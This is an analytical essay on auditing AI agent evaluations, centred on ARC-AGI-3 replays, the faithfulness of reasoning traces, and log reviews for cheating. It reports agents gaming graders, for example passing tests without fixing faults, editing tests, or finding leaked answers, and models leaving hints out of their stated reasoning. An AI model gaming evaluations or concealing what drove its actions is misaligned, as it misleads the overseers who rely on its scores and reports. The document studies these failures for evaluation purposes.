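Luck is a problem mainly on short levels. Suppose each turn offers four moves and only one sequence wins. A random player would find a four-move solution once in 256 tries, but a 20-move solution only about once in a trillion. Real levels often have several solutions, which improves the odds, but chance still can't explain quick wins on a series of long levels. A win can also come from a false theory of the game that happens to work on one level, a failure that ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*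 calls "Solved The Level, Didn't Learn The Game".

A more serious problem is that agents can search without acting in the game. RHAE doesn't count reasoning or tool use, so an agent that can run code may write its own simulation of a level, try a million moves there, and then play only the sequence that worked. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built Schema, a harness in which the model writes the game's rules as a program, tests the program against its observations of the game, and uses it to plan. The 99% is slightly inflated because they used another model to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the higher score.

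SARBLOH, an agent described in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), also writes search routines in Python and then commits to whole sequences of moves. In one run it cleared 143 of the 183 public levels. On those levels it typically used 23% fewer actions than the human baseline, and it reached the cap on 62% of them. Both figures exclude the 40 levels it failed to clear, where it may have understood much less.

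An agent that searches offline can try many plans in a simulation and still take few actions in the real game. The plan it finds will work only if the simulation is accurate about the parts of the game the plan depends on, so a low action count is still good evidence that the agent can predict what its actions will do. It is weaker evidence about how the agent planned. A person might see that a symbol has to change shape before it will open an exit, while the program might have tried route after route in its simulation until one ended in a win.

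Prior familiarity is a bigger problem, because it can produce low action counts without any learning during the test. The software company Agno runs agents on the public games either "cold", with no prior knowledge, or "warm", with notes from their own earlier plays. In a warm run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% and finished all 25 games in 7,189 actions, or about 290 per game. Because it started with those notes, its low count doesn't show that it learned the games quickly. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) reports 144 successful runs by people who were learning the same games while thinking aloud, and these took about 950 actions each. The researchers had told them that talking mattered more than speed, so their high counts don't show that they failed to understand the games.

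Keeping games private prevents this kind of rehearsal, but an agent may still know similar games. The designers try to keep the games distinct from one another. They treat two games as too similar if a single program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs. The designers acknowledge that a developer could still train a model on thousands of artificial games in the same style.

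Very low action counts can be a warning. The designers compare the fewest actions anyone needed on a first attempt with the fewest needed by someone who already knows the game, and treat the difference as the number of actions it takes to discover the rules. An agent that doesn't need these extra actions on its first attempt may have worked out the rules just by looking at the screen, or it may already have known them. Because RHAE is capped, it can't distinguish such an agent from one that beat the baseline by only 7%. Some researchers therefore publish more than the official score. *VISTA* adds total action counts, and *Witness* (2026), which describes another set of interactive puzzles, reports uncapped scores and compares agents with the shortest possible solution.

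## Replay analysis: how it is done and what it has found

Action counts and uncapped scores are more informative than a pass rate, but they still reduce a whole run to a few numbers. In *replay analysis*, a reviewer goes through the replay of a run, and the reasoning trace if there is one, to work out how the agent got its score. A behavioural audit does this systematically for many runs.

### The Atari pinball player

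An early example is *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which studied a neural network that had learned to play the Atari 2600 game Video Pinball and scored higher than people. The network produced button presses and no text, so the researchers needed some other way to find out what its choices depended on. They started from the value the network gave to its chosen action and worked backwards through its layers, dividing that value among the neurons according to how much each had contributed, until every pixel on the screen had a share. These shares formed a heatmap of the parts of the screen that mattered to the choice.

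A pinball player normally uses the flippers to keep the ball in play. After long training, the agent's heatmaps showed that it was ignoring them. Lapuschkin and colleagues then looked at those games and found that the agent steered the ball entirely by nudging the table. It passed the ball through a pipe at the top right four times, which earned an extra ball. Then it moved the ball to the left and passed it repeatedly through another scoring pipe. The game penalises players who nudge too much. The agent stayed just within the limit, but that much nudging would probably have ended its turn on a real pinball machine.

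The high score was therefore not evidence that the agent could use the flippers. The agent did show a different kind of skill by securing an extra ball before trying to score points.

An agent that played Breakout had a gap in its knowledge that was not visible in its score. In the game, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The agent learned to dig a tunnel at the side so that the ball bounced around above the wall, as good human players do. But late in a game, after losing a ball, it could get stuck pressing "right" with the paddle already at the edge, and never press the button that serves the next ball. This rarely mattered in ordinary play because the software replaced 10% of the agent's choices with random ones, and sooner or later one of these served the ball.

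Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that watching the games would have been a poor substitute for the heatmaps. A viewer can see the nudging, but would need to watch many games to be sure that the flippers play no part in the agent's decisions. For language-model agents, reviewers usually rely on the reasoning trace instead, which is much easier to read than a heatmap but may not give the real reason for a choice.

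### Analysing the logs of language-model agents

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, use the term "log analysis" for a wider practice that also covers the agent's instructions and the grader's decision. They recommend that analysts do four things:

1. Decide which claim the analysis is meant to test.
2. Check that the logs contain everything needed to test it.
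3. Write explicit criteria for each label, and compare the labels with human judgements on runs that played no part in writing the criteria.
4. Count how often each behaviour occurs in successful runs and in failed ones.

The fourth step matters because, for example, cheating that occurs almost only in failed runs can't have inflated the score much.

Kirgis and colleagues tried this on the airline tasks of tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark where an agent that does nothing can pass some of the tasks. They looked for tasks that agents almost always failed and that stronger agents failed relatively more often. They then used AI models to judge from the logs whether the agents' answers should have counted as correct, and checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as ambiguous instructions or a reference answer that contradicted the airline's policy. Without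 those tasks, the average chance that an agent would pass a task five times in a row rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Most of that rise is arithmetic. The two figures imply an average of only 1.6% on the faulty tasks, and removing the half of a test where almost every attempt fails nearly doubles the average, whatever caused the failures. The important finding is that the tasks were at fault, which the researchers could establish only by reading the logs and checking the tasks.

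The logs also revealed differences between agents with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about equally well on the repaired tasks, but simulated customers were roughly four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy. In other cases, logs show that a score is worthless. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that one agent supplied with tau-bench had examples from the test in its prompt, which the researchers discovered only after they had finished evaluating the agent.

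### The May 2026 study of ARC-AGI-3

In May 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published an analysis of 160 replays of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. ARC Prize describes the method as follows:

1. Download the logs, with actions and reasoning, of every run by the two models on the public games.
2. Write a strategy for each game to serve as the correct answer.
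3. Have coding agents (Codex and Claude Code) compare the model's reasoning with the strategy for each level and look for ways in which it failed.
4. Look for patterns across all of one model's games, and then across the two models.
5. Have a person check the findings.

A reviewer needs the written strategy to recognize that "this object rotates" is an incomplete account of a game, because the strategy explains what the rotation is for. But a coding agent looking for failures with one strategy as its guide may count a different approach as a failure even if it would have worked. The human check should catch some of these mistakes, though ARC Prize does not report how many findings the person checked or rejected.

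Kirgis and colleagues defend using AI models as judges by arguing that spotting a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than acting well over thousands of steps. This is convincing for checking whether an agent opened a certain file, but judging whether it has understood a rule is much harder.

### Partial discoveries and false analogies

According to ARC Prize, the most common failure was to notice correctly what an action did without working out its role in the game. The foundation calls this "True Local Effect, False World Model". In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a picture shown in the top left corner. By its fourth step, Opus 4.7 knew which action turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen another action apply paint. It never combined the two, and it scored zero. In cn04, where the player has to fit shapes together, Opus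 knew by step 23 that it could rotate a shape and then place it. But it tried to make whole shapes overlap, was following meaningless signs of progress in the top row by step 60, and again scored zero.

Some delay between seeing an effect and understanding it is normal. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, the study in which people played the public games while thinking aloud, reports that players took 91 actions on average between first triggering a mechanism and showing that they understood it, and that all of these players went on to win. One cn04 player thought a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, then discovered that clicking its white endpoint was enough and took back the earlier explanation. Opus's failure in cd82 was that it never worked out the rule behind the effect it saw.

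In other runs, the models mistook an unfamiliar game for one they knew. ARC Prize's list of the games they named includes Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. The clearest case is GPT-5.5's attempt at ls20, a game in which the player carries a symbol that works like a key. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes the model's suggestion that the game "could be more like 'Breakout,'" with a paddle and a ball. According to ARC Prize, the models built whole theories on such resemblances and then wasted actions testing them.

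The Decoder adds that a person who knew Breakout would almost never make this mistake. The ARC Prize study provides no evidence for that, and people do draw similar analogies. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, 26% of winning human runs included an analogy to something outside the game, compared with 22% of winning runs by AI agents. One person took an object in the game bp35 for a teleporting pipe from the Mario games and dropped the idea when it didn't work. An AI agent compared another game to peg solitaire and won. These figures cover only winning runs, so they can't show whether analogies make failure more likely. They do show that a player can draw an analogy and still learn the game, and the harm comes from keeping a bad one after evidence from the game contradicts it.

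### A level won on a false theory

The cases so far explain low scores. In the run that matters most to whether a high score shows understanding, Opus 4.7 won a level of ka59 for the wrong reason.

The first level of ka59 has two characters and two target outlines. The player can switch between the characters, but Opus treated clicking as a way to teleport the character it was already controlling. It still won the level in 37 actions. ARC Prize attributes the win to a coincidence between a misunderstood action and a "forgiving level".

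ARC Prize does not explain how the first level's layout let a player win despite the mistake, but the two theories would be hard to tell apart there. If a player clicks on the second character and control passes to it, the controlled character is now where the player clicked, as the teleporting theory predicts. The player can then move it to a target. The first character would still be standing where it had been, but a player could miss this clue and still win. The level apparently did not require the player to push anything or match shapes, so it did not expose the error in any other way.

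The action count was not a sign of it either. ka59 has seven levels, and the first carries 1/28 of the weight in RHAE. Opus took 37 actions on that level and scored 2.04% for the game, which implies a human baseline of about 28 actions. Opus therefore needed only about a third more actions than a typical person who succeeded. Someone who saw only that level's score would have had good reason to think Opus had learned how the game worked.

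Both theories predicted that Opus's moves would win the level, so the win was no evidence for one over the other. Opus still carried the false theory into the second level, where it became the rule "click each target to fill it". That level required pushing and matching shapes, so the clicks didn't work, and Opus never recovered.

In ARC Prize's human data, seven of ten players won the first level of ka59, but two of those seven got no further. Nobody knows whether those two also had a false theory, because the recordings contain only the players' actions.

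ARC Prize gives ar25 as a second example of a level solved without learning the game, but it is a weaker example. By its fourth step, Opus had noticed that two objects moved as mirror images of each other, and it won the first level. The second level introduced a mirror line that the player can move. Opus noticed this at step 227, but then began to assume rules that did not exist, such as having to punch holes in something. On this account, its theory was correct for the first level, and it failed when the game added something new. This is evidence that an agent may not build on what it has learned, which is a different problem from the one in ka59, where the agent won without learning the game.

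### Two models with different problems

ARC Prize describes Opus 4.7's problem as "wrong compression" and GPT-5.5's as "failure to compress", where compression means turning many observations into one compact theory. Opus did this quickly but often settled on a false theory and acted on it confidently, as in ka59. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and was more likely to mention the right one, but did not turn it into a plan. In ar25 it named the mirror effect, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. In ka59 it correctly identified the two outlines and the second character, but never committed to that reading.

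If this is right, Opus would do better by testing its theory before relying on it, and GPT-5.5 would do better by choosing a theory and following it through.

The scores were too close to zero to reveal any of this. An agent earns nothing for an unfinished level, whether it held one false theory or considered ten. If all 55 games in the official test had seven levels, a single perfect win on a first level would add about 0.065 percentage points to the overall score. GPT-5.5's 0.43% would then be worth about seven such wins and Opus's 0.18% about three. A difference of four tutorial levels is very little evidence of how either model reasons.

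However, the contrast may partly reflect how ARC Prize ran the tests. Opus's reasoning came from the standard setup. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in that setup, so ARC Prize ran it again in an "analysis mode" designed to get the model to explain how it was interpreting the game and deciding what to try next. A model that has to keep describing its options is likely to mention more of them.

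ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a series of posts from June, traces the problem to the original prompt. GPT and Gemini models tended to reply to it with only an action, while other models wrote out their reasoning. The prompt implied, but did not state, that the harness would carry the text of a reply forward to later turns. GPT-5.5 may therefore have played the official games without any notes from earlier turns, in which case its score of 0.43% could understate its ability. The foundation has since made the prompt explicit, but decided not to retest the six models it had already tested, which would have cost about $40,000.

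### What the study leaves out

By the standards Kirgis and colleagues recommend, the May study is a good source of examples but a weak source of statistics. ARC Prize names the most common failure but gives no rate for any of them. The detailed cases come from only five of the 25 public games, and four of the five are mainly about Opus. ARC Prize also does not report whether two reviewers working separately would put the same run in the same category. Agreement can't be assumed, because even in the ConceptARC study, pairs of researchers agreed on only about 85% of the rules, and a one-sentence rule is much easier to classify than a run of several hundred moves.

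There is no comparable analysis of human players either. The foundation's replays of people playing the same games don't record the players' reasoning, so they can't show how often people form false theories or win a level by misunderstanding it.

The official scores of 0.43% and 0.18% also come from the hidden semi-private games, while the replays show the easier public ones. The failures in the replays could plausibly explain the low official scores, but nobody outside the foundation can check whether the same failures occurred in the hidden games.

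The failures also depend on both the model and the harness. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* cites the May study as a reason to make agents write down their theories in a form they can test. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a harness that does this by having the agent write its account of the game as a program. A controller prompts the agent to simplify that program whenever progress seems to stall. An agent using this harness might abandon a theory like the one Opus had about ka59 sooner.

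The study mostly explains failure, because the two models lost nearly everything they played and there were few wins to examine. This limitation matters more now that ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 in November 2026. To find out whether a score like that reflects understanding, reviewers would have to search the wins for runs like the first level of ka59.

### Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on the same level

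The June posts allow a comparison of Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7 on the first level of ar25, which both won. Opus 4.8 took 24 actions and Opus 4.7 took 136. According to ARC Prize, Opus 4.8 had worked out the reflection rule by the fifth frame. It recorded that the blue object had moved three cells left and the orange one three cells right, and placed the mirror line at column 31.

If Opus 4.7's 136 actions and its 0.15% for the game come from the same run, the human baseline for this level is about 32 actions. In that case, Opus 4.8 did better than a typical person who succeeds. It also stated a rule precise enough to predict where the orange object would go next. This win is much stronger evidence of understanding than the one in ka59, but only because of the reasoning text, since both wins were reasonably efficient. The comparison rests on one run by each model, so it does not show how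 reliably Opus 4.8 would repeat this result.

The posts also contradict the May study. In May, ARC Prize wrote that Opus 4.7 had identified the mirror structure of ar25 "almost immediately" and won the first level with a correct reading of it. In June, it wrote that the same model had beaten the level by brute force and "never verbalized the rule". Opus 4.7 may have noticed the mirrored movement without stating it as a general rule, or the two accounts may describe different runs, but ARC Prize does not say. A published measure of agreement between reviewers would show how often such disagreements arise.

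The categories are also hard to apply to Opus 4.8's attempt at dc22. It realised that switches connected the parts of a maze and won three levels, but on the fourth it spent about 490 actions on five theories that contradicted one another. ARC Prize describes this as committing to a wrong sub-goal after early success, and says Opus 4.7 had not got far enough to show this failure. But Opus 4.7 had done something very similar in ka59, and going through five theories looks more like the behaviour of GPT-5.5, which could not settle on one.

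### False beliefs in winning runs

*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, published in October 2026, supplies some of what the May study lacks. Its researchers listed 354 mechanisms in the 25 public games, such as "if green support clicked then support is removed", and added code to detect when each one took effect. GPT-5.6 Sol then searched what the player had said or written for the first sign that the player understood the mechanism. The player had to state the mechanism correctly, or act on purpose in a way whose result ruled out other explanations. Winning a level did not count. The researchers checked 100 of the model's labels by hand and found 97 correct.

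They also counted false beliefs about how a game worked, leaving out guesses that the player had not accepted. In 119 winning runs by AI agents, they found 593 such beliefs, or about five per run. The agents later corrected 451 of them, but the researchers found no correction for the other 142, about one in four. These agents used stronger models and more elaborate harnesses than the ones in the May study, and they finished whole games, yet they apparently kept an average of more than one false belief per run.

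Not all of these are cases like ka59. A player can be wrong about something that never affects the outcome, or can drop a false belief without mentioning it. The researchers also give no accuracy figure for this set of labels, though they give one for the others. But the count shows that finishing a game, even one with several levels that build on one another, does not mean the agent's account of it was correct throughout.

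People expressed only 15 false beliefs in their 144 winning runs and corrected 11 of them. This doesn't show that people misunderstand these games far less often than the agents do, because people talking as they played left much of their thinking unsaid, and a reviewer can't count false beliefs they didn't express. The agents wrote their theories into notes and program code as explicit claims, which a reviewer can check against the game.

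## How far recorded reasoning can be trusted as evidence

An agent may not have been acting on a theory in its notes, even if the theory is correct. Reviewers usually assume that it was, and how safe that assumption is depends on the kind of record they are reading. The imaginary game from earlier, in which a door opens only for a block of the same colour, can illustrate this.

*Actions* show what the agent did, regardless of what it wrote. For example, a replay can prove that the agent carried the blue block to the blue door, but not whether it matched the colours or just took the nearest block.

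A model's written reasoning shows what it could put into words at the time. If it wrote "blue blocks open blue doors" before moving, it could already state the rule, but it may have chosen the move through some other process.

Files and code can show what the agent relied on, as long as the log shows the agent using them. Suppose the agent writes a program that simulates the doors, uses it to find a route, and plays that route. A reviewer can change the line about colours, run the program again and see whether the route changes. If it does, the agent's moves depended on that line. But a file the agent never reopened is only more written reasoning, and even a working program doesn't show whether the agent learned the rule in this game or remembered it from a similar one.

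### Testing whether stated reasoning is faithful

Reasoning is *faithful* if it accurately reflects what produced the answer or action. Researchers can't check this by reading the text alone, so they often plant a cause and see whether the model mentions it. Anthropic used this method in a 2025 study of multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a user suggesting it.
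3. Keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
4. Check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both models are from early 2025, so Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models, some of them newer. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did.

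The absence of a hint from a model's reasoning can be weak evidence that the hint had no effect. When a hint changed Seed-1.6-Flash's answer, the reasoning failed to acknowledge it about 60% of the time. The model's reasoning is therefore at most about 1.7 times as likely to omit a hint that had no effect as one that changed the answer. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the ratio could be as high as 10, so an omission could be stronger evidence.

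Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A leaked answer is a helpful hint, so if other models behave like this, their reasoning is least informative in the cases that inflate scores.

The exact rates depend on who or what judges the reasoning. Three automatic methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints in which a user suggested the answer, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

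Young also counted words related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their visible answers. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress it, but a model can mention a hint without recognising that it decided the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion paper, accordingly defines acknowledgment by keywords and treats it as separate from faithfulness. Still, the count shows that someone who reads only the final answers will miss many of the mentions.

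Hint experiments detect only what a model leaves out. To test whether the written reasoning affects the answer, researchers have to change it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting a thought into a model's reasoning, such as "I should avoid Lincoln". DeepSeek-R1's rate of giving the target answer fell from 99.7% to 26.4% when the inserted thought was extreme, and to 43.6% when it was plausible. R1 disclosed the inserted reasoning in only 5.1% of the extreme cases and 35.3% of the plausible ones. A reasoning trace can therefore strongly affect an answer even if the model's explanation of that answer omits it. Auditors thus have good reason to read the original trace instead of asking the model to explain its answer afterwards.

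*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests whether errors inserted into a model's reasoning affect what the model writes next, and finds that the role of the reasoning depends on the difficulty of the task. Results from multiple-choice questions may therefore be a poor guide to long games. If a harness gives the model only its own notes from earlier turns, anything the model remembers about those turns must come from the notes, but the notes could still leave out why it chose a particular move.

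### Why agreement is weaker than dependence

The ConceptARC study seems more reassuring. Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid a model produced matched the rule it stated. On text puzzles, they matched in 98.1% of o3's answers, 94.5% of Gemini's and 92.4% of Claude's. The figures for images were similar. These percentages exclude answers with missing or badly formatted grids and answers whose rules were too unclear to judge.

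This is good evidence against one kind of unfaithfulness, in which a model states one rule and visibly follows another. But a model might find the grid some other way and then write a rule that fits it. Several rules may also produce the same grid. In the puzzle about the middle colour, the intended rule and Claude's unintended one both gave the right answer, so either would have passed the check.

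The rules also came from the models' answers, not their reasoning traces. The prompt asked for the rule before the grid, so the rule could have influenced the grid, but the model had finished reasoning before it wrote either.

To test whether a model's output depends on the rule it stated, a researcher would replace that rule with a different one and let the model continue. If the grid followed the new rule, the written rule was controlling the output. If the grid stayed the same, the model was relying on something else. Beger and colleagues did not run this test. Their figures make it reasonable to treat the rules as a rough guide to how the models solved the puzzles, especially across hundreds of tasks, but are weaker evidence of how a model solved any particular one.

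### When the reasoning is missing

Some developers withhold their models' reasoning or release only a summary. For this reason, ARC Prize had to use a separate run in its "analysis mode" to study GPT-5.5. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* leaves GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of reasoning because the institute did not have full access to theirs.

Full access to recorded reasoning may not help if the model wrote none at the important moment. Claude Opus 4.7 varies how much it writes before each action, and AISI found that it rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that counted as cheating. Other models often wrote reasoning that did not discuss the cheating. Questioning the models afterwards did not make up for this, because they inconsistently acknowledged what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

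A harness may also carry reasoning from one turn to the next in an encrypted form that the model can use but an auditor can't read. A move that looks like a lucky guess in the log may therefore follow from something the model worked out ten turns earlier.

Without an agent's recorded reasoning, an auditor can still establish that the agent opened an answer file, tried every button in turn, or repeated an action that had already failed. The auditor can also change details of the task, such as the color of doors or the position of blocks, and see whether the agent still chooses correctly. But actions alone can't distinguish two rules that lead to the same moves in every version the auditor tries. A missing record also isn't evidence that the agent had no reason for what it did.

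### Audits of many runs

Auditors can learn much of what they want to know about cheating from an agent's actions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched logs from its past evaluations for agents that had cheated. Hamin and Edelman summarise the November 2025 results in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*.

In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three AI models read each log together with the task's score, its intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat, with examples of what did and did not count as cheating. They could also report cheating that the list did not cover. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI used detections with an average confidence of at least 5. People then checked every reported case of successful cheating.

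| Benchmark | How agents passed | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 software faults) | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without properly fixing the fault | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (15 tasks) | Achieved the required effect without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

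In one CVE-Bench run, GPT-4o was supposed to make a server stop responding by exploiting a specific flaw. It sent the server endless random data instead, and the grader recorded a success.

CAISI did not publish corrected scores, but readers can estimate the change from the table. The percentages are shares of all logs, so counting the cheated runs as failures would lower the average pass rate by the same number of percentage points. The drop would be small on every benchmark except CVE-Bench, but it would vary by model. All five cases of passing SWE-bench Verified's tests without a proper fix came from o4-mini, and counting them as failures would lower that model's score by one percentage point.

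CAISI found that unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the secret text that solves a Cybench puzzle, and none succeeded. Some models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the grader restores them before scoring. Counting attempts would have greatly overstated the effect of cheating on scores. The Decoder reports that AISI more recently found attempts in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs for five models, with 475 runs per model. These figures could also overstate the effect because they count attempts. AISI says it reviews transcripts by hand and knows of no successful cheating in its published capability results.

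The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* project looked for a wider range of behaviour. It ran 21,730 tests of nine models on nine benchmarks, then used GPT-5 to review 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks for shortcuts, broken instructions, misused tools, faults in the environment, and signs that agents had checked their work and corrected mistakes.

The most relevant result is from AssistantBench, where agents answer questions by searching the web. GPT-5 flagged 44.7% of successful runs for breaking an instruction, which on this benchmark meant giving an answer without doing all the research needed to support it. In one example, an agent found the closest bar and said it had wheelchair access without checking. GPT-5 flagged 67.0% of failed runs, so doing the research was associated with success, but a correct answer was still weak evidence that the agent had done it.

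In eight other AssistantBench cases, agents came across the official answer online but, according to the transcripts, did not always use it. GPT-4.1, for example, found an answer in a summary of a paper, decided against using it and continued with the task. Someone who only searched the logs for the answer would have counted this run as cheating.

The review changed the published scores only once, when it revealed the leaked test examples in the tau-bench agent's prompt. The researchers discarded all of that agent's results, which had cost about $1,000.

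Some of the study's other figures are less informative than they look. GPT-5 flagged an "environmental barrier" in 56.4% of failed AssistantBench runs and only 2.3% of successful ones. But the flag was defined to apply only to runs that ended without a final answer, so nearly all flagged runs were bound to fail. The researchers also acknowledge that fixing a flagged problem might only have exposed the next one. To find out, they would have had to restore each run to the point of failure, correct the error and let the agent continue, which they lacked the resources to do.

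### How accurate model reviewers are

Reading thousands of long transcripts by hand would be too expensive, so the value of these audits depends on how well models review them. The highest published accuracy is in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at AISI, CAISI, the evaluation group METR and elsewhere. The guide's example model reviewer sorted transcripts by whether and how an agent had refused a task, and its labels matched a researcher's on 99.0% of 400 samples.

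Refusals are unusually easy to recognise. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* study, people agreed with 87% of 49 flags for broken instructions on AssistantBench, 94% of 36 on tau-bench, and all 31 flags for verifying work on CORE-Bench. With only 31 flags, the true rate of agreement on CORE-Bench could still be about 90%. These figures don't measure how well a model can judge whether an agent understood a game.

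They also leave out missed cases, because the researchers checked only transcripts that GPT-5 had flagged. AISI tested its reviewer against known examples of cheating, but still describes its rates as lower bounds. Dubois and colleagues recommend also reading a sample of unflagged transcripts, but this works poorly for rare behaviour. If a reviewer has missed cheating in 0.3% of the transcripts it passed, a person who reads 300 of them at random has about a 40% chance of finding no cheating.

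CAISI missed fewer cases of cheating by starting with "overzealous" reviewer models, which flagged anything suspicious, such as any internet search. People then went through the false alarms and tightened the definitions. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* adds that disagreements between the three reviewer models helped reveal unclear rules, and that clearer instructions to the tested agents also reduced false alarms.

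According to Dubois and colleagues, reviewer models sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript, struggle with long inputs, and may favour text written by themselves or by similar models. Their guide recommends making reviewers cite the lines that support each judgment, so that a person can check them. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool for long transcripts that also links its account of a run to the original passages, and keeps information taken directly from the log separate from labels supplied by a model. A reader can use these citations to check whether the agent opened a file, but not whether a sentence such as "the block fits here" shows that the agent knew why it fits.

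### Reading the intended solution into a trace

Reviewers who know the intended solution can easily misread a trace. They may take a vague remark about colours for the intended rule about doors, or mistake a sound but unfamiliar method for confusion. The ARC Prize reviewers worked from a written strategy for each game, and Beger and colleagues classified rules with the designers' rules in front of them. High agreement between reviewers doesn't rule out this kind of error, because people using the same answer key may make the same mistake.

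However, reviewers can make more mistakes when they don't have the solution. CAISI's reviewer models raised many false alarms on hacking puzzles, where designers hide the answer in all kinds of ways, and became much more reliable once they had the official solutions. A reviewer needs the solution to judge whether an agent bypassed the task, but not to describe what the agent seemed to believe. One person who doesn't know the solution could therefore read the trace and write down the agent's apparent theory, and another could compare that theory with the real rules.

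Researchers can also hide from raters the model's name and whether it won. Dubois and colleagues advise that human raters ideally not know the automated reviewer's verdict or what result the researcher expects. A rater who knows that Opus won the first level of ka59 has a reason to be generous when interpreting its remarks about clicking.

Setting categories in advance limits how far reviewers can adjust their standards to fit a run. The categories should include one for methods that work but that nobody intended, like Beger and colleagues' "correct-unintended" class. Otherwise, reviewers will have to call such methods either understanding or error. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) restricts its model reviewer further, to judging only whether the reasoning and the final answer agree. Its instructions tell the reviewer to separate ideas that the reviewed model only considered from its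 conclusions, and to make no claims about whether the answer is true or what happened inside that model. The reviewer doesn't use the intended solution, so that solution can't bias its judgment, but such a narrow judgment also provides little evidence about whether the agent understands the concept.

Having reviewers predict what the agent will do next is a better test of their readings than blinding or fixed categories, neither of which can show that a reading is correct. In ka59, for example, a reviewer could read Opus's trace up to the end of the first level and write down how it would play the second. A reviewer who thought Opus knew that clicking switched characters would expect it to select a character and then move it, while one who had noticed the teleporting theory would expect it to click on the targets, which is what it did. If reviewers habitually read understanding into traces,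 their predictions will fail whenever an agent's misunderstanding affects what it does.

The reviewer's predictions should be compared with predictions made from the actions alone. If reading the trace doesn't improve the predictions, it adds little information about how the agent will behave. The test also works only when the rival interpretations lead to different moves, and an agent's reasoning may change between levels. Dubois and colleagues say it is still an open question which patterns in transcripts predict later outcomes. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, lists among the field's unsolved problems whether logs contain enough evidence and whether claims based on them are valid.

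## What the 2026 jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores shows

In March 2026, the best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. Few high scores are better evidence of understanding, because the ARC Prize Foundation kept the games hidden, nobody explained the rules, and the scoring penalised long searches.

The official scores rose like this:

| When | Model | Standard harness | Developer's own settings |
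|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| By December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| By December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| By December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before. The foundation had time to test Opus 5 only at "high" reasoning effort, so it might have scored better at a higher setting. The December figures come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026*.

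Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which many people compared, are not from the same test. Sol's score came from the standard harness, while Astra's came from an adapter that preserves more of the model's memory. On the standard harness, the score still rose about eightfold in two months, from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

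### What each harness preserves

A language model has no memory between requests, so it can use earlier information only if the harness sends it again. In ARC-AGI-3 the model replies once per action, so the harness determines what the agent remembers of the game.

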